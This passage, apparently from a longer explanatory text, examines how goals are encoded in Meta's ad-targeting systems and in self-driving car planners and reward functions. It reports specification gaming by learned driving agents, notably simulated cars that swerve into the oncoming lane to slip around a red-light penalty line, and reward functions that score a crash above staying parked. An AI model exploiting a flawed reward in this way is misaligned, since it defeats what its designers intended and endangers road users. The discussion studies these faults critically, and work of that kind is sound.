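In the shoe example, this gives 10 cents for A and 30 cents for B, which reverses the ranking. But nobody can observe both probabilities for the same person at the same moment. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining incrementality* that every complication in the field arises because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. A model can learn the second probability reliably only if the platform withholds the ad from some people at random.

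An advertiser that withholds a working ad from a tenth of its audience gives up roughly a tenth of the extra sales the campaign would have produced. Facebook charges nothing for a Conversion Lift experiment and absorbs the small difference in price when it shows the runner-up ad instead, but it doesn't compensate the advertiser for the lost sales. Gordon and colleagues mention that marketing departments can face internal pressure to skip the control group so that the campaign reaches as many people as possible.

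Noise is a larger obstacle. Suppose 1% of people buy without the ad and 1.05% buy with it, a 5% lift. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial needs about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the 1% purchase rate itself to within a tenth of its value takes only about 38,000 people. A targeting model needs even more data because it has to estimate the difference separately for each kind of person. With ten kinds of customer and effects of similar size, the trial would need nearly 13 million people. Even among Facebook's large experiments, about 40% of those that measured final steps such as purchases could not distinguish the lift from zero.

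Predicted purchase has lasted so long as a target because it is a precise measure of what advertisers want, though a biased one. For a small shop with a few hundred sales a month, an estimate of its ads' incremental effect based on its own data would be mostly noise, and the shop might do worse by following it than by targeting predicted purchases.

One way to deal with the shortage of data is to use data from other campaigns. Nordqvist (2026), in *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales*, reports on a working paper in which Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer used 2,226 randomised Meta experiments to predict the additional conversions from campaigns that had not run such tests. (A conversion is whatever action the advertiser pays for.) The approach seems promising for deciding how much to spend. It will be less reliable for advertisers unlike those who run experiments,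 a difference the same researchers warned about in their 2022 paper. Predicting a campaign's total also does not identify the people whom the ad persuades.

Meta also offers an attribution setting based on incremental effect. According to Loomer (2025), in *Incremental Attribution Explained*, Meta announced it in autumn 2024 and released it in spring 2025. Attribution is the rule by which a platform credits sales to ads. Under Meta's standard setting, a sale counts if it follows the ad within a set period of one to seven days. Under the incremental setting, a machine learning model predicts which sales the ads caused. According to Meta's documentation, quoted by Social Media Today, the choice "informs ad delivery" as well as credit, so an advertiser who switches settings changes both the system's encoded goal and the report.

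It is hard for outsiders to judge how good that model is. *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, sampled client accounts that had spent $1.05 million in April 2025. Meta's model classed about 13% of their reported conversions as non-incremental. In the median Facebook experiment, by contrast, about 95% of purchases by people who saw the ads would have happened anyway. The two figures cover different sales, since Meta reports only those within its time window and the experiments included them all, but the gap is wide enough that an advertiser should want a randomised test before relying on the model. Seer Interactive describes Meta's method as comparing people who saw ads with people who did not. That comparison is sound if Meta withheld the ads at random, but if the second group merely happened not to see them,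 it has the weakness that Gordon and colleagues documented.

Meta also offers A/B tests, which compare two versions of an ad. In these tests, the delivery system still shows each version to the people it predicts will respond to it, so one version may beat the other because it reached different people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) addresses this problem.

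Even a perfect estimate of an ad's incremental effect would measure how well the ad persuades people, not whether they benefit. A misleading ad for a food supplement might have a large incremental effect because no informed person would buy the product unprompted. Optimising for incremental sales stops an advertiser from paying for customers it already had, but it does not account for whether the new customers are glad they bought. The auction takes this into account only to the extent that unhappy viewers lower the ad's quality score.

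### Campaigns that run themselves

Over the same period, advertisers have been handing more of these decisions to the platforms. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* reported that Meta aimed to require only a business goal and a budget from advertisers by 2026. In June 2026 Meta announced a platform that, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, needs only context and guidance from the advertiser and handles the rest. Advantage+, Meta's main set of automated tools, had an annual revenue rate of $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and PPC Land reported further growth in July 2026.

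Advertisers have good reasons to delegate, since few small businesses employ a statistician and the platform can compare thousands of combinations of audience and placement that a person would never try. On a call with investors, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had been setting up every campaign by hand. Li said the brand saw a 13% incremental lift in purchases after it let the software choose the audience, placements and division of the budget. Meta selected this single success, so it shows that automation can help but not how often it does.

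Some of the choices that move to the platform look technical but determine what the campaign is for. When the software chooses the audience, it also splits the budget between existing customers and strangers, which is the choice between A and B. If its target is reported purchases, it will tend to favour A. When it writes or selects the ad, it determines what the company promises. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* notes that Meta's machine learning also controls all three values in the auction formula, including the bid, and that advertisers cannot see them. An advertiser can give Meta a maximum bid, but Meta calculates the effective bid that enters the auction.

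The platform can also change what counts as a sale. Advertisers measure purchases with the Meta Pixel, code that they place on a page such as an order confirmation to notify Meta when the page loads. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12* that from 12 November 2026 the Pixel counts more conversions by matching on the shopper's own device, unless advertisers opt out. Rijo notes that Meta had not disclosed whether the recovered sales would feed into bidding. If they do, the software will maximise a different quantity for advertisers who haven't opted out.

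Even if Meta acts in good faith, its interests are not identical to the advertiser's. In the shoe example, bidding on incremental rather than predicted purchases cuts the highest bid from $2.00 to 30 cents. Advertisers might then offer more for each incremental sale, and the platform would gain in the long run if they trusted its figures and spent more. In the short run, a platform that earns money by showing ads, and also counts how many sales they produced, has little reason to make the change quickly.

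It is fairly safe for an advertiser to let the platform choose audiences and placements, because the advertiser can withhold the whole campaign from a random group and compare sales in its own accounts. It should be slower to let the platform define a sale or decide how sales are credited to ads, since it would then be using the platform's measure to check the platform's work. Even a well-run test measures only the automated campaign's overall effect, so an advertiser that gets a poor result may be unable to tell whether the audience, the message or the bidding was at fault.

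## Weighing safety against progress in a self-driving car

An advertiser can at least state its goal in money. The designer of a self-driving car has to combine metres of progress, the comfort of passengers and the chance of hitting someone, which have no common unit. The usual method is a weighted sum like the one for the two-second gap, with more terms:

score = *w*₁ × progress − *w*₂ × collisions − *w*₃ × harsh braking and steering − *w*₄ × distance from the lane centre − *w*₅ × speed above the limit

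A planner applies a formula like this while the car is moving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner called the Predictive Driver Model, which won a planning competition in 2023. It calculates where all other road users will be if they hold their current velocity for four seconds. It then generates 15 plans with different target speeds, scores each for rule-following, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score. If a weight in the formula changes, the new value applies from the next plan.

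Reinforcement learning applies the formula earlier, during training. A neural network drives in a simulator and receives a reward at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward it can expect over a whole drive. The finished car does not calculate the reward. The reward's weights shaped the network during training, so changing one normally means retraining the network.

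### What a crash costs in metres

The weights a designer gives to progress and crashes determine how much progress offsets a crash. If the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 for a crash, a kilometre of progress offsets a crash. Designers rarely state the trade-off in these terms, and in some published reward functions very little progress is enough. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, included a sample reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists its terms. The car earned 1 point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for the greatest possible collision damage, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offset wrecking the car.

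The simulated drive also ended at a collision, so the car lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. This gives a moving car a reason to avoid crashing, but a trip that ends in a crash can still score higher than staying parked. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 500 points, while a parked car earned none.

Knox's team, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving to look for this fault across the field. The 19 included every such paper they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue. They examined ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward in three cases: a successful trip, a trip that goes well until a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space.

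Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than parking. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, so for ordinary driving the count is six out of eight. In a typical case, the car earned up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and lost 10 points for a collision. At the best-rewarded speed, it could earn those 10 points in about a metre of driving. These findings cover research code published up to 2021 and don't show what any manufacturer was using on the road.

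### How much risk a reward function accepts

Ranking a crash below parking is a low bar, because the penalty can still be far too small. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. In their example a crash scores −10, staying parked scores −5 and a successful trip scores 10. If *p* is the chance of success, the two options are equal when

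−5 = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.25. Driving has the higher expected total as soon as more than one trip in four succeeds.

To convert this to distance, suppose the route is one kilometre long. At the indifference point there are three crashes for every successful trip, so successful trips contribute a third of a kilometre per crash. The crashed trip covers half the route, which adds 0.5 kilometres. The car therefore travels 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 kilometres per crash.

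Keeping the other two scores fixed shows how large the penalty would have to be for a stricter standard.

| Score for a crash | Distance per crash at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.83 km |
| −100 | 6.8 km |
| −1,000 | 67 km |
| −30,000 | 2,000 km |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how often a drunk teenager crashes. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at or above a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. None of the nine reward functions required driving that safe. The two that ranked parking above crashing had indifference points of 1.02 and 0.11 kilometres per crash, and even the stricter of them would favour driving at about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

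The comparison is rough because the human figures leave out unreported minor bumps, and the 0.11 comes from a task that consists only of crossing a junction, where crashes are concentrated. But if a car met such a junction only once per kilometre, the same reward function would still allow a crash about every six kilometres, so the conclusion does not depend on these details.

### Eight checks for a reward function

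Both tests belong to a list of eight. Failing one of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, and failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, with no guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely offered a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Totals that rank two journeys differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked the crash above parking |
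| Risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts too many crashes | All 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | No catastrophic case; one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but earns or costs nothing | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice, such as repair costs and collision damage | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the trained car looks right | All 8 whose authors described their process |
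| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a good result, so that the learner gets more frequent hints. Some of the 13 papers rewarded a car for staying near the centre of its lane, for overtaking or for steering straight. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The mild loophole in the table came from the racing game, where a reward for staying in the middle of the track kept cars off the fastest line.

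Saving fuel, like keeping lane position, can conflict with avoiding a crash. But Knox and colleagues argue that people care about fuel, so with the right weight in the formula, a trade between fuel and safety can leave them better off. Giving up safety for lane position is a bad trade whatever the weight, because nobody cares about lane position for its own sake.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged if the designer gives every situation a score and bases those rewards only on changes in that score. A car that drives in a circle then gains nothing, because it returns to the score it started with. Otherwise, a learner rewarded for progress can keep circling to collect the same reward.

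### Why researchers keep crash penalties low

Lenient crash penalties let a car keep practicing while it learns to drive. An untrained network acts at random, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that its simulated cars crashed frequently at first. If each crash deducts 30,000 points, the algorithm soon learns, correctly, that its current driving is too dangerous, so the car stops moving, gets no more practice and never improves.

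Knox and colleagues reply that the acceptable risk of a crash is part of the task and should not depend on how well the learner currently drives. They suggest starting from a network that already drives reasonably well, or using leniency as a temporary form of shaping, in which the designer starts with a small collision weight and raises it to its true value as the car improves. The argument is sound, but they did not show that training works this way. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, still lists learning from rare rewards as an open problem.

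Knox and colleagues also propose money as a common unit for setting the true weights. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, one death counts as much as 580,000 hours of delay. This method makes the exchange rate explicit and takes it from public policy, which is better than adjusting numbers until a simulation looks right. Breaking a traffic law or frightening a passenger is harder to price. Progress is also hard to value. If each metre counts equally, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

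### Training with many weights at once

Since 2025 some researchers have stopped choosing a single set of weights for training. They use self-play, in which copies of one network drive most or all of the cars in a simulation and learn from interacting with one another. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained this way on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow.

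*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses the same approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the team hopes to run a real car. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws random weights for every car and gives the network that car's weights as input. One network learns to drive under many weightings, and an engineer can choose among them later without retraining. Distelzweig and colleagues used ten such weights to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from a single network.

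In the Tartu simulator, a car earns 0.25 points for reaching each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart. Hitting another vehicle costs

*C* × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

where *C* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second and the strictest setting, a crash costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints or 40 seconds of driving. On a route of eight waypoints, a successful trip earns 2 points, a crash halfway leaves −1 and parking earns about 0. Ignoring the small terms for lane position, the indifference point is one success for every two crashes, or about 400 metres per crash.

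By that test, the reward is as lenient as those of 2021. Yet Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow, whose reward they copied in most respects, was reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. An indifference point shows how much risk would still be worth taking if the only alternative were to stay at home. But a skilled driver can usually avoid a crash by giving up a second or two, so even a small penalty is enough to make that worthwhile. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely means much less progress, or when the car is not yet skilled.

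The Tartu data support this reading. Cars with a very low weight on hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, at least one car had *C* below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs include such a car.

Behaviour that the reward omitted or described badly caused more trouble than the size of the weights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA and the Tartu simulator define running a red light differently.

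The reward also had no term for giving way. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts, the cars never collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome only once. When a pedestrian was already on a crossing, the car drove across in front of them 15% of the time. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for being inside a junction on red, but they have yet to find a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, which a weighted term for yielding would require.

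Another weakness of self-play is that cars learn to suit each other. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play driver on 1,000 difficult scenes. It averaged 59 out of 100 among cars driven by a network trained in the same way and 37 among cars replaying real traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions" that do not work among people, and they add a small amount of human driving to the training. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving to supply part of the reward. *TerraZero* (2026), however, argues that penalties for departing from human examples limit what a car can discover by tying it to the recorded behaviour. Self-play may not be necessary, since *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage over training one car at a time among other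 simulated traffic.

### Scores that multiply safety

Researchers also need a formula for comparing finished systems. A widely used one comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. The system under test sees a scene and *BrainWAM* (2026) explains that it must then produce a four-second plan. A simulator carries out the plan while the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and calculates

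score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The collision term can be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the type of crash, according to *DriveWLA* (2026). Hitting a static object brings the smaller penalty, and a crash that is not the car's fault brings none, according to *DriveFuture* (2026). The road term falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. *MORE* (2026) explains that progress is measured relative to a safe upper bound, which the Predictive Driver Model estimates.

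According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), the formula multiplies some terms so that a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, regardless of progress. The terms it adds can compensate for one another, so a system may give up some comfort to gain progress. A car that stays put safely and comfortably scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a car that runs into another vehicle scores 0. NAVSIM therefore passes the test that seven of the nine older reward functions failed.

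However, this protection applies only within one scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the scores. Averaging lets progress in some scenes offset crashes in others. Raising progress by ten percentage points adds 0.042 to a scene's score, so doing this in 24 scenes makes up for a crash in one that would otherwise have earned full marks. A system that scores 1 in more than 58% of scenes and crashes in the rest beats one that never moves. This does little harm when researchers compare systems that crash equally rarely, but it would be a terrible standard for deciding whether to put a car on the road. Strict priority among rules avoids the problem because no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

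The second version of NAVSIM adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms and lane keeping to the weighted ones. To allow for human judgement, it gives the system under test full marks on any term where the human driver in the recording scored zero, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) also describes. A car can cross a line to pass a parked lorry without losing points if the human did too. But the rule also excuses the system wherever the human drove badly.

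A high benchmark score may also mean only that the test was easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that on nuPlan Val14, another popular benchmark, a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions beat several advanced learned systems. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a car can merge into busy traffic.

### Asking a language model to write the reward

If people choose weights badly, software might do better. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a single instruction for a racing game: win while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions in code, with weights. The researchers trained a driver on each of five of these functions, a second model compared the results, and a person commented on the best one before the next round.

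After four rounds, all ten runs of the experiment produced drivers that stayed within set limits on time spent touching other cars and off the track. Three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level driver with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When a language model gave the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten stayed within the limits, so a sentence about sportsmanship was not enough without a person's comments.

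The weights were still the main weakness of the model's reward functions. The model tended to propose much the same terms each time, and when Ma and colleagues retuned the weights, the reward functions became almost interchangeable. They conclude that better tuning might produce good drivers more consistently.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, tried something similar with overtaking in CARLA. In dense traffic, a car trained on an expert's reward succeeded in 62% of trials, and one trained with their system succeeded in 93%. But their system also chose the order in which the car practised in easy and hard traffic. When a language model wrote only the reward, the car succeeded in 48% of trials with the first draft and 70% after five revisions. Automating the reward alone therefore gained 8 percentage points over the expert's reward, compared with 31 for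 the full system.

In both projects, the software repeats the cycle of testing and adjusting that Knox and colleagues list as a warning sign. It makes more attempts than a person could, but a person still decides what counts as success. Peng and colleagues define success as the share of trips that finish in time without a collision, which leaves out whether the car frightened anyone.

### How rewards change what a model attends to

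Two cars with similar scores may have learned to watch for different things. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini et al., 2026) compared three networks with the same design and training data but different rewards. The first lost 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The second also gained 0.2 points for each tenth of a second in which it made progress, so half a second of progress offset the penalty for a crash, and it lost 0.2 whenever it was off its route. The third had further terms for comfort, the speed limit and being less than 1.5 seconds from a collision.

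All three networks drove about equally well, with accuracy between 96.7% and 97.4%. Benabdelouahad and colleagues then measured attention, the share of weight that a network gives to each part of its input. The planned route received 7% of the attention in the first network, 34% in the second and 16% in the third. The third network gave more attention to other vehicles than the second did (5.6% against 4.2%), including in many scenes with no threat of collision.

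This is useful evidence that terms in a reward affect more than the final score, though the 7% comes from only three scenes and researchers disagree about how much attention explains a network's decisions. An engineer could use the method to check whether a new penalty has changed what the car monitors, but not whether the car will brake in time.

### What people still write by hand

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to train a network to copy recorded human driving. Engineers then don't have to decide how many metres of progress a crash is worth, because the recordings reflect the tradeoffs the drivers made. But engineers still have to choose the recordings, and hurried drivers trade safety against progress differently from patient ones. If the trained network drives too aggressively, there is no single number to change.

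The engineer also has to define what counts as a good copy. A common measure is the distance between the network's path and the human's, but then an error of half a metre towards a cyclist counts the same as one towards an empty verge. Benchmarks such as NAVSIM therefore check for collisions separately, which means developers again rely on hand-written weights when they choose the best network.

Some methods infer a reward function from human driving instead of copying the driving. Knox and colleagues point out that these methods traditionally learn only the weights, while a person still lists the attributes, such as progress or distance from other cars. A large neural network could learn the attributes as well, but then nobody would have an independent statement of the correct reward to check it against. The eight checks from Knox and colleagues would still detect a learned reward that ranked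 a crash above parking.

Engineers also still largely determine the maps, the routes and what the car can sense, and these choices can strongly affect how it drives. The Tartu cars' map used one symbol for both stop signs and give-way signs, so Sisask and colleagues chose not to penalise crossing either, and in CARLA the cars often ran stop signs. For behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as yielding, the researchers suggest adding human examples to self-play.

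Hand-written rules can also decide when a learned driver takes control. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid in which the Predictive Driver Model, a hand-written planner, drives by default. If all 15 of its plans score zero because each would hit something, leave the road or make no progress, a network trained by self-play takes over. In the 1,000 difficult scenes with replayed human traffic, the hybrid scored 52. The hand-written planner scored 21 on its own, the self-play network 37, and a network trained to copy human traffic 38. When the surrounding cars were the cautious ones, the hybrid scored 39 and the self-play network 40.

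## Writing road safety as rules with an order of priority

If a car's goal is a weighted sum of safety and progress, a large enough gain in progress can outweigh a crash. Engineers can instead write safety as conditions that the car may not trade for progress, but they must then decide what it should do when it cannot meet every condition.

### A following distance that comes with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought it was impractical to show that a car was safe enough through test mileage. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level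 of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and changing even one line of the planning software would mean repeating the test.

The five rules of RSS are an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or force its way through just because it has priority. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

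For the first rule, RSS assumes the worst case within stated limits over the next few seconds. The follower, at speed *v*ᵣ, takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be speeding up at a rate *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The leader, at speed *v*𝑓, brakes at once, at a rate of at most *B*.

1. While responding, the follower covers *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ.
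2. Braking to a stop from that speed takes a further (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*.
3. The leader covers *v*𝑓²/2*B* before it stops.

As with the two cars on ice, the gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*𝑓²/2*B*

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the cars are moving at the same speed, the follower slows down more gradually than the leader, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

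Suppose the follower is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and the leader at 20 (45 mph). The follower takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 5. The leader brakes at 8. The follower covers 12.75 metres while responding and 67.6 while braking, and the leader covers 25 while braking. The gap must therefore be at least about 55 metres, slightly more than the 50 given by the two-second rule.

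The speeds are measurements, but the braking rates are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Follower brakes at least | Leader brakes at most | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 47 m |
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 55 m |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 60 m |
| 5 m/s² | no limit | 80 m |
| 7 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36 m |

A company that assumes the car ahead will never brake harder than 6 m/s² can let its cars drive 8 metres closer than one that assumes 8 m/s². If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², a car following at the shorter gap can hit it at about 9 metres per second (20 mph), even though the follower obeyed its rule throughout. Assuming no limit on braking removes that risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every car would then have to treat the one ahead as a stationary object, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set these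 values, because each value determines what one driver may assume about another.

With the values fixed, RSS specifies what the car must do when the gap falls below *d*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The definition of *d* guarantees that each episode ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or the car at a standstill. The next episode can only begin from there, so the car never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, and confirmed that the model rules out these collisions. The proof still assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than *B*, which is an assumption about the environment, like the dry road in the two-second rule.

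When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because the rule only requires cars to hold back. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to avoid such contradictions.

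The designers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) could not avoid social judgements. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Ranking the rules

Traffic rules can conflict. If an obstacle blocks the lane and there is no time to stop, a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting it. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to specify which rule takes priority. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which the car-parts maker Aptiv then owned.

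In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that measures how badly a plan breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. No plan is forbidden outright, because sometimes every available plan breaks a rule and the car still has to choose one.

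The designer then ranks the rules, but doesn't have to rank every pair. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more severely than *y*, *x* does better on some higher-ranked rule. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a solid line, swerving across the line is better than hitting a person in the lane, however long the car spends on the wrong side. If something is in the other lane, the swerve may itself break the collision rule.

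Censi and colleagues illustrate a conflict with four plans for getting past an obstacle. Plan A stays in the lane and is blocked. Plan B gets past without leaving the lane but comes too close to the obstacle. Plans C and D cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, but D takes a longer route.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not get blocked | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Stay in the lane | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken |
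| Keep clear of obstacles | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Keep the path short | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

The rulebook ranks getting past first and path length last, with lane keeping and clearance in between and not ranked against each other. Plan A loses to all the others because it breaks the top rule. C beats D because it is shorter and they are otherwise the same. B and C cannot be compared, since B breaks the clearance rule and C breaks the lane rule, and neither rule outranks the other. The car squeezes past on plan B if the designer ranks lane keeping higher, or crosses the line on plan C if the designer ranks clearance higher.

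Leaving the pair unranked helps people writing the specification see which decision they still have to make. A weighted sum would have selected B or C without anyone noticing there was a choice. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public discussion and leave the rest to developers. They also allow local rules to be added to a basic international rulebook, but adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom could overturn existing rankings.

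One of their examples shows why it matters who ranks the rules, since its ranking suits a company worried about liability better than the people in the crash. This time, swerving around the obstacle would hit an oncoming car. They split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would not, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Because the order is strict, a car following the same rulebook would choose a violent crash that is someone else's fault over a light scrape that is its own.

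### When strict priority keeps a car standing still

Strict ranking also has a practical weakness. If a rule measures clearance in metres, two plans almost never tie on it, so it determines nearly every choice and the rules below it rarely have any effect. This doesn't happen in the four-plan example because all plans beyond a clearance threshold count as equal.

The difficulty is greater in reinforcement learning, where the car compares noisy estimates of future reward. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a car under strict priority may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and so stay still. At a junction, for example, waiting nearly always leaves slightly more clearance than pulling out.

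They fix this by adding a tolerance. If two actions' scores on an objective differ by no more than the tolerance, they tie, and the software compares them on the next objective down. To produce the scores, the network estimates a range of possible future totals for each action on each objective, and the software compares that range with the best values that any action achieves. Suppose waiting scores 0 for clearance and pulling out scores −0.1. With no tolerance the car would wait, but with a tolerance of 0.2 the two actions tie and it can pull out to make progress.

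Abouelazm and colleagues ranked five objectives in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They trained cars to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them on three junctions not used in training. The comparison car used a weighted sum of the same objectives. Each cell below gives the share of trips that succeeded, with the share that ended in a collision in brackets.

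| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Weighted sum | Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | Ranked, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% (25%) | 76% (22%) | 82% (18%) |
| 75% | 51% (47%) | 58% (40%) | 68% (31%) |
| 100% | 43% (54%) | 46% (51%) | 64% (35%) |

Ranking the objectives helped most in heavy traffic, and the smaller tolerance did better throughout. Giving the weighted-sum car a larger network didn't close the gap. But each method had only three training runs, and at full density the weighted-sum car's success rate varied by about 18 points either way, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. A car that collides on a third of its trips is also far from safe enough for the road.

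With a tolerance of 0.2, almost every trip ended in success, a collision or a departure from the road, so these cars were not getting stuck. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test a tolerance of zero, so their warning about standing still is plausible but untested here.

The tolerance also brings back some of the trade-offs that ranking was meant to prevent. If two actions differ only slightly in their risk of a collision, they count as tied on safety, and the car may take the riskier one because it makes more progress. A designer can set a smaller tolerance for safety than for comfort, but both numbers are hard to interpret in terms of actual driving. The method rescales every objective before comparing actions, so a tolerance of 0.2 does not correspond to any fixed distance or chance of a crash.

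### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American school buses stop traffic with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October because of the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident and states that similar ones were likely to have happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

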